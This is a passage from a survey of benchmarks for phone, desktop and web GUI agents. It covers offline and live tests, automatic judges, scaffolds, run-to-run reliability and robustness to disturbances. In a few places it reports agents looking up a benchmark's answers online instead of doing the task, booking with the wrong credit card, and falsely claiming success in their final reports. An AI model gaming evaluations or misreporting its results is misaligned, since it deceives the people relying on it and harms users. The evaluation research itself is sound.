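Offline results can also be a reasonable guide to live ones if the test accepts more than one action. Wang and colleagues built AgentNetBench, an offline test of this kind for desktop computers, because live tests need a lot of setup and computing power. It draws on their collection of 22,625 recorded tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, which average 18.6 steps. They report that its scores approximate live results. But even if an offline test ranks models in the same order as a live one, its scores may not show how many tasks each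 model would complete.

### Accepting several actions at each step

The simplest fix is to keep one recorded path and add other acceptable actions at each step. To build MobiBench, Im and colleagues started with recordings from four existing datasets. Two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed possible actions for every screen. Annotators removed the unacceptable ones and added any that were missing, and three annotators decided the final list by majority vote.

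The test accepts any action on the list as correct, but it always moves the agent to the next screen of the recorded path and changes the agent's history to show the recorded action. If the agent chooses to type in the search bar but the demonstrator used a shortcut, the agent next sees the screen that the shortcut opened.

This method removed nearly all of the single-path test's error in m3a's overall success rate. It worked less well within groups of tasks:

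| AndroidWorld tasks | Number of tasks | Human judges | Single path | Several accepted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 steps | 20 | 33.9% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 to 11 steps | 56 | 31.5% | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| 12 or more steps | 29 | 24.5% | 0% | 19.5% |
| Up to 25 elements per screen | 43 | 46.5% | 20.9% | 41.9% |
| 26 to 40 elements per screen | 46 | 24.4% | 6.5% | 21.7% |
| More than 40 elements per screen | 16 | 17.4% | 29.2% | 47.9% |
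| All tasks | 105 | 32.3% | 16.2% | 34.0% |

Im and colleagues report that MobiBench has 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. This figure matches a comparison of the two overall success rates, 34.0% and 32.3%, the first of which is about 5% higher than the second. Such a comparison doesn't show that the benchmark and the evaluators reached the same verdict on about 95 of every 100 tasks. A benchmark could get this score while passing many tasks that the evaluators marked as failures, as long as it failed about as many that they marked as successes.

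The table shows errors of this kind. MobiBench's scores were about five points too low on the simplest screens and about 30 points too high on the most crowded ones. Its average error across the three element-count groups, weighted by number of tasks, is about 8 points, still much smaller than the single-path test's 20 points.

Im and colleagues think the overestimate on crowded screens occurs because the recorded paths are often the shortest. An agent may choose a valid but longer route through several menus. On a real phone, it would have to finish that route, with more chances to go wrong, but MobiBench accepts the first action and puts the agent back on the short path.

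This cannot be the whole explanation, because the single-path test also gave too high a score on crowded screens (29.2%, against 17.4% from the human judges). An agent that passes this test has taken every recorded action, so it has never left the short path. Some of the difference may come from actions that work in a recording but fail on a running phone. It may also be chance, since the group has only 16 tasks and the agent attempted each one three times.

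MobiBench also fails an agent after a single wrong action, so it cannot show whether the agent would have recovered. Im and colleagues suggest adding recordings that contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues already have such recordings for desktop computers, because they let annotators leave their mistakes in. They use the recordings to train models to notice and correct errors.

The comparison with human judges covers only one agent, so it does not show whether MobiBench would rank several agents correctly. The method might raise the score of an agent that often takes long routes more than the score of one that usually takes the shortest route.

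### Task graphs

A task graph lets an agent follow its own route through the recorded screens. Zhan and colleagues use this method for the 119 recorded tasks in ElderBench, their test based on older adults' requests. Annotators carried out each task several times on real phones. Software then compared the recorded screens by their text, app and layout, and merged those that appeared to show the same state. In the graph, each merged screen is a point and each recorded action is an arrow to the next screen.

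When an agent takes a recorded action, it moves to the screen that action led to in the recording, so a longer route still takes more steps. The agent passes if it reaches the final screen and declares the task finished. A tap can be up to 50 pixels off, about 5% of the width of a 1,080-pixel-wide screen, and typed text only has to be similar to the recorded text.

The agents' scores on these recorded tasks were much lower than on ElderBench's 130 live tasks, and their order was different too:

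| Model | Live tasks completed | Recorded tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM | 51.5% | 20.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8% | 31.1% |

Qwen3-VL-Plus did best of these five on the live tasks and worst on the recorded ones, while UI-Venus-1.5 did the opposite. Zhan and colleagues think the strict graph may explain part of the drop, since an agent fails if it takes a valid action that no annotator recorded. But the two sets cover different tasks and apps. The recorded tasks include payments and ride-hailing, which may be harder, so it is unclear from these results how much of the drop comes from the grading.

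Merging screens can also introduce errors. Two shopping carts may look almost the same even though one has shoes in the wrong size. If the software treated them as the same screen, an agent could choose the wrong size and still pass.

The main obstacle to better graphs is the amount of recording they require. Im and colleagues needed 991 screens to cover one path through each of their AndroidWorld tasks, and they estimate that covering every valid path would take about 6,533.

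## Tests that run the agent in live apps and websites

A live test lets the agent take any route and grades the outcome, so it needs no recorded path. AndroidWorld, the most widely used live test for phones, grades with programs that inspect the phone afterwards. Online-Mind2Web runs on real websites and uses people or an AI judge to grade. The best agents of 2026 complete about 86% of AndroidWorld's tasks and 98% of Online-Mind2Web's, so neither test separates the strongest agents well any more. These scores don't carry over to commercial phone apps. One agent completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks but only 42.0% of those in a test on physical phones.

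### AndroidWorld: one task from setup to check

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, wrote 116 tasks for 20 Android apps. (Rawles was also the first author of the AITW paper.) Each task is a template with blanks. One asks the agent to create an event in Simple Calendar Pro, an open-source calendar app, with a given date, time, title, description and length. The test runs like this:

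1. The software prepares an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13, sets its clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023, and puts the calendar into a known state.
2. It fills in the blanks at random. The agent might have to create a 45-minute event called "Dentist" at 14:00 on October 20.
3. The agent receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and acts until it declares the task finished or reaches the step limit, which is usually twice the number of steps a person needed.
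4. A program checks whether the calendar now contains an event with these details. It makes no difference how the agent created it.
5. The software cleans up, so that the next task starts from a known state too.

The program can do this because Android's developer tools give it access to the phone's files, databases and settings. Where that is impractical, as with a timer that the agent must set but not start, the program reads the elements on the screen instead. Some tasks have two parts, such as writing a note and then sending it as a text message, and each part is worth half a point.

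MobiBench counted 17,458 lines of checking code, which is harder to write because it has to work for every random version of each task. The random details are still useful because they can change the result. The best agent in the 2024 paper completed between 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks, depending on which details it received. It failed all 20 attempts to add an expense with one fixed set of details, but often succeeded when the details varied.

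AndroidWorld varies each task only in details such as names and dates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the apps. AndroidWorld also has no automatic check that every random version of a task is feasible, so an agent might occasionally fail because the task is impossible.

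### Online-Mind2Web: judging without access to the website's data

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks on the live web for *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated recordings. Their live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. It keeps 167 of the original tasks, rewrites 24, takes 34 from an earlier live version and adds 75 new ones. Each task starts on a specified website, and the researchers told agents not to use Google Search.

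A tester can't inspect a real shop's database, so someone has to judge each attempt from the agent's actions and screenshots. In the 2025 study at least two people did this, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its requirements, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search.
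2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. A model reads the task, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

The second step is needed because an attempt can produce more than 100 screenshots. Some earlier judges took all of them as input and exceeded their input limits. Others used only the last one, which may not show a filter that the agent set earlier.

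The judge's instructions, which *FocusMem* (2026) reproduces, are strict about how the agent completes a task. For example, if the task asks for the cheapest item, the agent must use the site's sort function. An agent that instead reads the results and correctly picks the cheapest item may fail.

WebJudge does not read the agent's final answer, because these answers often contain false claims that mislead a judge. An agent could therefore open the right page, give the user the wrong price and still pass. The human reviewers also worked from actions and screenshots, so comparing WebJudge's verdicts with theirs would not reveal this kind of error.

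### How often the judge agrees with people

The table shows the success rates that Xue and colleagues obtained from people and from WebJudge, using two different OpenAI models.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
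| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

With o4-mini, the judge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, so it misjudged about 43 of each agent's 300 tasks. The success rates it gave still differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points on average, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge wrongly passed 7 of 150 attempts and wrongly failed 14. It was wrong 14% of the time, but the success rate it gave was off by less than 5 points.

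WebJudge graded all six agents too leniently when it used GPT-4o and too strictly when it used o4-mini. Operator's score differs by 13.5 points between the two models, so a WebJudge score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the model used. OSU NLP, the Ohio State group that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, asks developers to use o4-mini.

Newer judges agree with people more often. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduces one that also looks at the requests a page sends to its server, which can show whether a filter was really applied. It agreed with people on 97.0% of attempts by three of these agents, compared with 84.7% to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge. Some of the improvement may come from the newer model it ran on, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

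### Why WebVoyager's scores were so much higher

Before Online-Mind2Web, developers mostly tested web agents on WebVoyager, another live benchmark, and reported success rates close to 90% for Browser Use and Operator. Under human grading on Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use completed 30.0% of tasks and Operator 61.3%. Four of the six agents completed no more than about 30% of tasks, and three of those did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

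One cause is that WebVoyager's tasks are easier. A language model generated many of them, and they cover only 15 websites. Xue and colleagues built an agent that only writes a Google query and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web and 3% of the hard tasks there. *OpenWebRL* (2026) also found that a model took fewer steps per attempt on WebVoyager (8.0) than on Online-Mind2Web (11.5), counting failed attempts.

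WebVoyager's automatic judge was also too lenient. It relies on the agent's final answer, and it often marked false reports of success as correct. When Xue and colleagues tested it on five of their six agents, it agreed with human graders on an average of only 74% or 79% of attempts, depending on the model used as the judge. The comparison doesn't show how much of Browser Use's 60-point drop comes from WebVoyager's easier tasks and how much from its more lenient grading.

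All the agents still did worse on longer tasks. Average success fell by 31.6 points from easy tasks (up to five steps for a person) to medium ones, and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard tasks (11 steps or more). More than half of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

### The same model with different scaffolds

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. The scaffold is the program that shows the model each page and carries out its actions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They tested Online-Mind2Web with two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use. The leaderboard's results page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists the success rate and the cost of running all the tasks:

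| Model | With the better scaffold | Cost | With the other scaffold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42.3% | $171 | 32.0% | $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 | 36.7% | $246 |
| o3, medium effort | 39.0% | $259 | 29.0% | $372 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | $926 | 28.3% | $292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | $237 | 30.3% | $271 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 31.7% | $162 | 18.3% | $201 |
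| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | $9 | 26.7% | $5 |

GPT-5 scored 10 points higher with SeeAct than with Browser-Use, while Gemini did better with Browser-Use. That 10-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 when each used its better scaffold. The gaps of two or three points between the top results could easily be chance, because each result comes from a single run.

On October 5, 2026, the leaderboard's maintainers announced that they had counted some responses twice, so some of the listed costs are exactly double what they should be. Even if the $736 for Browser-Use with GPT-5 is really $368, it cost more than twice as much as SeeAct with the same model and did worse. But the smaller cost difference with o3 could disappear or reverse. The maintainers have also stopped adding new models, so the newest one in the table is from August 2025.

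### What live grading still gets wrong

Live websites can change, so Online-Mind2Web's team replaces tasks that stop working. Scores from different years may therefore be based on slightly different tasks. The team also left out sites with strong bot protection. This is fair to the agents, which could not have finished those tasks, but they will be less useful to people who need those sites than their scores suggest.

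Checking only the outcome can miss harm done along the way. Kapoor and colleagues read the records of attempts on some of their other benchmarks and found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card and looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. Similarly, a program that checks only for a new calendar event would not detect that the agent had changed a setting while creating it.

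Grading programs can also be too strict. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, human experts judged 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts successful, but only 30.8% passed under the benchmark's own rules, according to figures that Xue and colleagues collected.

AndroidWorld has a further limitation in its apps, which need no login and store their data on the phone. Rawles and colleagues argue that open-source apps can be harder than popular ones because their designs are less polished. In one notes app, their agent kept searching for a "delete all" button that didn't exist. But the results in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) suggest that commercial apps are harder overall:

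| Agent | AndroidWorld | HyMobileWorld, on physical phones |
|---|---|---|
| HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | 42.0% |
| UI-Venus 1.5 A3B | 77.6% | 9.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.5% | 44.7% |

HyMobileWorld's tasks are in Chinese and differ from AndroidWorld's, so the type of app is only one possible reason for the drop. Still, HyMobileAgent's lead over UI-Venus grew from 5 points on AndroidWorld to 32 on HyMobileWorld, and Seed 2.0 Pro went from last of the three to first, so AndroidWorld scores were a poor guide to which would do best on HyMobileWorld.

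### MobileBench-OL: commercial apps on real phones

MobileBench-OL addresses this problem with 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps on real phones, including apps that require a login. Since Wu and colleagues can't read these apps' databases, they define success by what appears on the screen and what the agent taps. To switch to a random profile picture, for example, the agent must tap "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle", but it can reach those buttons by any route.

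Live apps are harder to reset than an emulator because changes to a real account persist. After each round, an agent carries out 255 reverse tasks, such as turning off the large-text mode that an earlier task turned on. Human reviewers judged that more than 90% of these resets worked. Some actions, such as a daily sign-in, can't be undone, so an agent also passes if it finds the message "Signed in today".

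The benchmark has five parts. The table shows success rates for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best open model in the paper, and Mobile-Agent-V2, which uses a commercial model.

| Part | Tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Mobile-Agent-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular apps | 310 | 61.0% | 46.5% |
| Less common apps | 340 | 41.8% | 33.5% |
| Long tasks, 20 steps or more | 60 | 15.0% | 3.3% |
| Functions the agent must search for | 60 | 38.3% | 41.7% |
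| Popular apps with disruptions | 310 | 56.8% | 37.4% |

In the last part, each step has a 20% chance of a disruption. An action may run twice or not at all, a page may load slowly, or a pop-up may cover the screen. Pop-ups lowered completion rates the most. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed about 60% of the tasks with each of the other disruptions but 42% with pop-ups.

Wu and colleagues' automatic grading matched human grading on 97.5% of UI-TARS-1.5's attempts. Agreement may be lower for other agents, because the researchers used that model's attempts when developing the success rules. The rules are more likely to misgrade an agent that takes a route the researchers never saw. The 12 agents tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

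### VenusBench-Mobile: unclear requests and changed screens

VenusBench-Mobile, by Gong and colleagues, keeps AndroidWorld's open-source apps, adds seven more, and makes the tasks harder. A program grades some tasks, and an AI judge grades those that require understanding an image or a written answer.

The best agent, Gemini-3-Pro with UI-Venus-72B, completed 36.9% of the main tasks overall and 75.0% of those with interruptions such as incoming calls, but only 4.6% of those where the request conflicts with what is on the phone. One such request is to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four. The agent should ask the user what to do, but nearly all the agents tested didn't. AndroidWorld has no tasks of this kind.

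In a separate test of stability, Gong and colleagues ran each of 20 tasks in five versions: the original, a Chinese translation, a rewording in English, a dark colour scheme and a tablet in landscape mode. An agent passes a task only if it completes all five versions. Gemini-3-Pro completed between 25% and 35% of the tasks in each version but passed only three (15%). Six of the nine agents passed none.

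These figures don't show how much of the instability comes from the changes. An agent that succeeds only some of the time would also fail at least once in five attempts at the original task, and the researchers did not repeat that task for comparison.

In the 2026 test by Zhu and colleagues with seven imitation apps, no model completed more than 20% of the most realistic tasks. In *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents that handled clear instructions well scored below 50% when they had to work out the user's preferences or decide whether to act at all.

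### The latest scores

On AndroidWorld, the best agents now do better than the 80.0% that people achieved in the 2024 study.

| Agent | Score | Source and date | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coati | 86.5% | *Coati*, November 2026 | Average of three trials |
| Holo4-27B | 85.1% | H Company, September 2026 | Company's own scaffold, average of two to four runs |
| HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | *HyMobileAgent*, July 2026 | No partial credit |
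| MobileRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 | 81.9% | *AndroidFlux*, October 2026 | Run by other researchers |

The Holo4 score comes from LLM Reference, a site that tracks model results. *Coati* (2026) reports 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8% for its agent's three trials. This seven-point spread is wider than the gaps between the four agents in the table, so AndroidWorld no longer ranks the best agents reliably. It can still show larger differences when one team tests all the agents under the same conditions. In Coati's tests, for example, the next-best agent, Artemis, averaged 77.6%.

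Scores from different teams can differ widely. FinalRun's developers published a score of 97.4% for their agent, but *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports 71.6% for it and *Coati* reports 59.9%. The teams may have used different models or settings. The HyMobileAgent paper lists Gemini 3.1 at 80.2%, while the Apple team that compared Android with the iPhone measured 60.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The way an agent controls the phone also affects its score. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.0% on AndroidWorld in HyMobileAgent's comparison but 71.8% in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), where it typed system commands instead of using the screen. AndroidWorld's programs accept this because they check the result, so a high score does not always show that an agent can operate a graphical interface. A higher step limit can also raise scores. On MobileWorld, a harder Android test, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives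 Qwen-UI-Agent-27B 82.1% with 50 steps and 85.5% with 100.

Progress on Online-Mind2Web has been even faster. The best score in the 2025 paper was 61.3%. In 2026, the human-graded ranking in Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists Hark's Handoff at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3%. According to Steel's April 2026 overview, *Online-Mind2Web*, reported scores depend heavily on whether people, WebJudge or a developer's own judge did the grading, but people graded both Handoff and Navigator n1.5.

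Handoff's and Navigator's scores differ by about one task out of 300, so the benchmark can't show which is better. It can still separate them from weaker agents. ACT-2, which runs on GPT-5.4, completed 57.3% of all tasks and 35.1% of the hard ones, while Handoff completed every hard task.

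## What the scores show about reliability

An agent that completes 60% of tasks may complete the same 60% every time, or it may succeed and fail unpredictably on all of them. An average score on AITW, Mind2Web, AITZ or ScreenQA does not show which, and it gives little information about how an agent handles a pop-up or its own mistakes. Agents often do poorly in these respects on newer tests. In one, disturbances such as a rotated screen or a notification lowered six models' success rates by 13 to 25 percentage points. In another, about half of the successful attempts contained a detour or a loop.

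### Four questions about an agent

Someone who wants to rely on an agent needs to know how often it succeeds on average, whether it succeeds every time on the same task, whether it copes with changed conditions, and what it does when it fails. The four datasets mainly answer the question about averages:

| Dataset | Average success | Same task repeated | Changed conditions | Behaviour after a mistake |
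|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITW | Yes, on recorded steps | Only variation in the model itself | New Android version, apps and wording | No |
| Mind2Web | Yes, on recorded steps and tasks | Only variation in the model itself | New websites and subject areas | No |
| AITZ | Yes, on recorded steps | Only variation in the model itself | New instructions, often from familiar templates | No, only where the first mistake occurs |
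| ScreenQA | Yes, on questions | Only variation in the model itself | No separate test | No, but some questions test whether a model invents an answer |

Researchers can repeat an offline test, but every run uses the same screens. On a real phone, the clock, notifications and loading times change from run to run.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistent actions and consistent costs. An agent might always book the right flight but take different steps in the app each time, which would make its work harder to audit.

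### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose two agents have an average success rate of 60%. The first always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has a 60% chance on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 60% of tasks, but the second does so on only $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The second agent would complete about 99% of tasks at least once, so a developer who reports the best of five attempts could make it look almost perfect.

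Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measure consistency by running each task $n$ times and counting its successes, $c$. They then estimate the probability that $k$ runs would all succeed:

$$\text{success in all } k \text{ runs} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ runs chosen at random from the $n$ all succeeded. If an agent completes a task in 8 of 10 runs, the estimated probability that every run succeeds is 62% for two runs and 22% for five.

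On OSWorld, a live test on desktop computers, an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% every time. It completed about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others.

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, also ran an agent from the company Minitap repeatedly on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, with new dates, names and other details in each run. For web browsers and other interfaces, *ComponentBench* (2026) repeats 278 tasks that test individual interface components. The last column below shows how many tasks each agent would complete every time if all tasks were equally difficult for it and the runs were independent.

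| Agent | Test | Runs per task | Average success | Success every time | Expected if all tasks were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitap, final version | AndroidWorld | 3 | 98.0% | 94.0% | 94% |
| Minitap, earlier version | AndroidWorld | 2 | 83.2% | 75.9% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | OSWorld | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
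| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini, from screenshots | ComponentBench | 2 | 52.5% | about 44% | 28% |

Most of these agents are more consistent than the last column suggests, because some tasks are easy for them and others are nearly impossible. The final version of Minitap's agent is an exception. It failed about 7 of its 348 runs, spread over seven tasks, so it apparently failed each of those tasks once. Its failures are rare, but a user could not prevent them by avoiding certain tasks.

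GPT-5 mini's result on ComponentBench shows that an average can hide inconsistency. The model scored 52.5% in both runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. About 24 tasks went from success to failure, and about 24 went from failure to success.

Minitap's 98.0% on AndroidWorld is well above Coati's reported 86.5% from the same month. The "100%" in the subtitle of Favreau and colleagues' paper is a different measure, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. They also developed the agent on other versions of the same 116 tasks. The agent completed only about 71% of MobileMiniWoB++, a set of 92 short web-control tasks that they had not used in development. On November 9, 2026, the public AndroidWorld leaderboard listed five other agents at 100%, each from a single trial.

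### Why identical runs differ

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, which can make their results vary between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned this randomness off for three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Each model's average completion rate was still higher than the share of tasks it completed in all three runs.

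Some variation remains because the computer itself never behaves exactly the same way twice. According to *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), two screenshots taken after a clean reset can already differ in the clock, notifications and text rendering. A slow page or an unexpected dialog can then change the result of a click, and with it the agent's next decision. In one example, two runs took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of desktop tasks scored zero in at least one of three runs and more than zero in another.

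Unclear instructions are another cause, because an agent may interpret the same request differently each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld tasks to state what counted as success. GPT-5 then completed 57.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67.3%, up from 61.2%. The added details came from the grading programs, so part of the gain may come from telling agents what the grader checks. Real users can't provide that information, but an agent could ask them what they mean.

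### How much of a score is chance

Even if an agent behaved the same way every time, its score would depend on which tasks the researchers happened to choose. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Flan-T5-XL, for example, completed nine (5.1%) of Mind2Web's 177 tasks on unfamiliar websites. With so few successes, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the tasks seem to come from only about ten websites.

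An agent's score of 80% on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Halving that margin would require four times as many tasks.

AITW's test sets are so large that Rawles and colleagues report a margin of error below 0.1 points for their trained agents. That margin is correct for more recordings of the same kind, but most of the recordings repeat the 306 instructions for Google apps. More recordings of the same instruction would add almost no evidence about how an agent would handle a new one.

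A perfect score also leaves some doubt. An agent with a true failure rate of $q$ would complete all 506 episodes in AITZ's test set without an error with probability $(1-q)^{506}$. This probability falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.6%, so a failure rate of up to about 0.6% remains possible at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day would see a failure about every two or three weeks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 episodes without an error. A single perfect run on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks leaves a failure rate of up to 2.5% possible.

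All of these limits apply only to tasks like those in the test, which for AITZ means English requests on emulated phones.

### AndroidReality: the same tasks with disturbances

A recording can't interrupt the agent halfway through a task, but a live test can. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, added 24 kinds of disturbance to AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. They fall into three groups:

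- changes to the display, such as larger text, a dark theme, landscape orientation or a half-loaded page;
- problems with actions, such as a delay, a tap that has no effect, a frozen app or a sudden return to the home screen;
- interruptions, such as advertisements, permission requests, notifications and update prompts.

Each task had one disturbance, which was the same for every model. The goal and the program that checked the result did not change. The table shows the six models tested both with and without disturbances.

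| Model | Without disturbances | With disturbances | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 |

GUI-Owl-1.5-32B did best without disturbances, but the much smaller GUI-Owl-7B did best with them. The five-point difference between the two could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all six models got worse with disturbances, since random variation between runs should have raised some of their scores.

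Liu, Da and colleagues report that disturbances lowered the scores of all eight models they tested by 13 to 36 points. They took the scores without disturbances for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and UI-TARS-7B-SFT from earlier work instead of measuring them. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the 36-point drop. For UI-TARS-7B-SFT, their results for the three groups of disturbances imply a drop of only about 7 points, which is below the reported range.

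It is harder to tell which disturbances are worst. The researchers conclude that problems with actions have the smallest effect, but GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost more points from them (20) than from display changes (14). The groups also contain different tasks, and some disturbances appear in very few tasks. Message notifications reduced the six models' average success from 73% to 13%, but judging by the percentages, this result appears to cover only five tasks, each attempted once.

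The failed attempts followed four patterns. Some agents tapped where a button had been before the layout changed, sometimes dozens of times. Others carried on as if a failed tap had worked, and sometimes declared the task complete on a screen that had never changed. Some treated an advertisement or security warning as part of the task. Others closed the interruption correctly but then lost track of the task, although they had completed the same task without the interruption.

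To reduce these failures, the researchers had GUI-Owl-7B check for all four problems before every action. Its failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The improvement without disturbances suggests that the same weaknesses also cause failures in the ordinary test, although these results also come from single runs.

All eight models in AndroidReality are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may cope better. In the OSWorld study, cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, while Kimi 2.5's hardly changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also repeated the tasks on an unchanged screen for comparison, which VenusBench-Mobile's stability test did not do. That comparison makes it easier to attribute the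 extra failures to the cosmetic changes, at least for Claude, whose decline was statistically significant.

### GraceBench: detours in successful runs

A live test that checks only the final result scores a direct route and a long, difficult one as the same success. GraceBench, a test from October 2026, also assesses the route. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models attempt 169 tasks on physical Android phones, in ten apps including Douyin, Xiaohongshu and the map service Amap. Each model received every task once as a short request and once as detailed directions, for a total of 3,718 runs.

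Before the test, the researchers explored each app and mapped its screens and the actions that connect them. The ten maps contain 2,909 screens in total. During the test, an AI evaluator used video of each step to find the agent's position on the map. It labelled the step as on the path, off the path, a return to the path, or an action with no real effect. It also marked loops, in which the agent repeated actions without making progress.

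The agents succeeded in 1,294 runs, about 35% of the total. In 663 of these (51%), they left the path or got into a loop at least once. Failed runs were much less stable. With short requests, agents were off the path at 36% of steps in failed runs, compared with 14% in successful ones.

Some of the recorded detours may have been harmless or even valid, because a step also counts as off the path if it leads to a screen missing from the map. The evaluator's labels seem fairly accurate. Human reviewers checked 3,487 steps without seeing those labels, and their agreement with the evaluator ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers did not check runs by GUI-Owl or UI-TARS.

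The table shows results for short requests. A recovery means the agent returned to the path, whether or not it then finished the task.

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps off the path | Detours followed by a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 58.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 27.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 85.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 23.7% | 38.1% | 83.0% |
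| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the 11 models but the lowest recovery rate. It also came last on a score that combines how often and how quickly a model recovers. These results do not show that it handles the same mistake worse than the others, because each model had to recover only from its own errors. A strong model may avoid easy mistakes and make mostly difficult ones, while a weaker model that often opens the wrong menu and presses Back will have a high recovery rate, as UI-TARS-1.5-7B did despite completing only 15% of its tasks.

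GraceBench also limits each run to 15 actions. The researchers' routes average 7.0 steps, so most tasks leave room for a few mistakes, but the longest route takes all 15. An agent that would eventually have recovered from a mistake may run out of actions and be counted as a failure. AndroidReality's limit was much looser, at 20 times the number of steps a person needed.

Detailed directions kept agents closer to the path but did not clearly help them finish. The agents completed 639 runs with detailed directions and 655 with short requests, so knowing the route wasn't enough to prevent most failures.

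### GUI-RobustEval: the same mistake for every agent

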